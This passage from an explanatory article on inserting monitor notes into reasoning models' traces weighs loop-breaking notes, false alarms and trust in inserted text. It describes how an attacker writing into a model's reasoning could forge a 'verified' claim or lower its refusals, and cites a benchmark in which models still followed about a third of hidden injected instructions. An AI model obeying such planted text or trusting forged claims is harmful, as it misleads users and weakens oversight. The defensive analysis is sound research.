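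The model might also count the squares again to check the note, or take the note as a signal to finish and answer that 31 dominoes fit. If the monitor misidentifies what has failed, the note could cause underthinking. On a board that dominoes can cover, for example, the note might redirect the model to another approach when it was close to finding the arrangement.

A note may also leave the cause of the loop in place. Dang and colleagues looked at traces in which a distilled model got stuck repeating the same text while counting letters. The model's immediate guess was right for 4.4% of those questions, compared with 17.3% of all questions. The loops might simply have come from harder questions. But if the wrong guess kept drawing the model back, a note wouldn't remove the cause, because the question that prompted the guess is still in the input. They deleted the question in one experiment,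 but a redirected model needs it to try a new approach.

Finally, the alarm may be false. Let *a* be the share of alarms that are correct, *r* the share of real loops in which the note rescues the answer, and *h* the share of normal traces in which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The note increases the number of right answers only if

$$ar > (1-a)h$$

In the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on ordinary questions, about 16% of the loop predictor's alarms were correct. If the note rescues 30% of real loops, it does more harm than good once it spoils more than 5.7% of the normal traces it interrupts. A correct and easily checked note might stay below that limit. But untrained R1-Distill-7B lost nine percentage points on MATH-500 after receiving feedback from Wang and colleagues' evaluator, and a loss of that size on normal traces would outweigh the rescued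 loops.

The program should therefore limit the number of notes, as Think-with-Me does, and end the trace if the same loop returns. Otherwise the notes could become part of the loop.

### Telling good insertions from bad ones

Models rejected false facts in von Recum and colleagues' tests and true updates in Wu and colleagues' tests. Both results could reflect a tendency to stick with the question or the model's earlier work when inserted text conflicts with either. This tendency would protect a model from errors but also make it harder to correct.

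The conflict is mildest when the model can check the text. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, a distilled model responded to a correct inserted step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. The model can also easily check the 64 − 2 in the domino note. But it can't check whether a user meant 85 minutes, so it has to decide whether to trust the source.

Wu and colleagues made models accept updates by adding a claim that the update was verified. But the model hadn't verified anything, and an attacker who could write into the reasoning could add the same claim. A model that trusts such a claim wherever it appears becomes easier to mislead as well as to correct.

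A safer approach is to mark trusted text in a way that outsiders can't copy. Think-with-Me puts its feedback between special tags, and without them its AIME accuracy fell from 73.9% to 57.9%. That experiment tested whether the model could tell feedback from its own reasoning, but it didn't test whether the tags would stop an attacker. To stop one, the program running the model would have to remove the tags from web pages, tool results and any other outside text.

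Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning can also help it ignore instructions hidden in its input. *Thinking Intervention* tested this on SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated instruction in the material the model is given to process. R1-Distill-32B ignored the hidden instruction 34.8% of the time. Inserting a sentence at the start of its reasoning that told it to follow only the instructions in the task itself raised this to 50.2%. Adding a reminder to the prompt as well raised it to 66.4%, so the model still followed about a third of the hidden instructions.

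The ability to insert text into a model's reasoning is convenient, but it is also a security risk. If one inserted sentence can make a model refuse harmful requests far more often, another could probably make it refuse them less often. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* advises providers to weigh this risk before giving the public such access. Providers that allow it should mark the inserted text in their logs. Otherwise, anyone who reads the trace could mistake the monitor's words for the model's.
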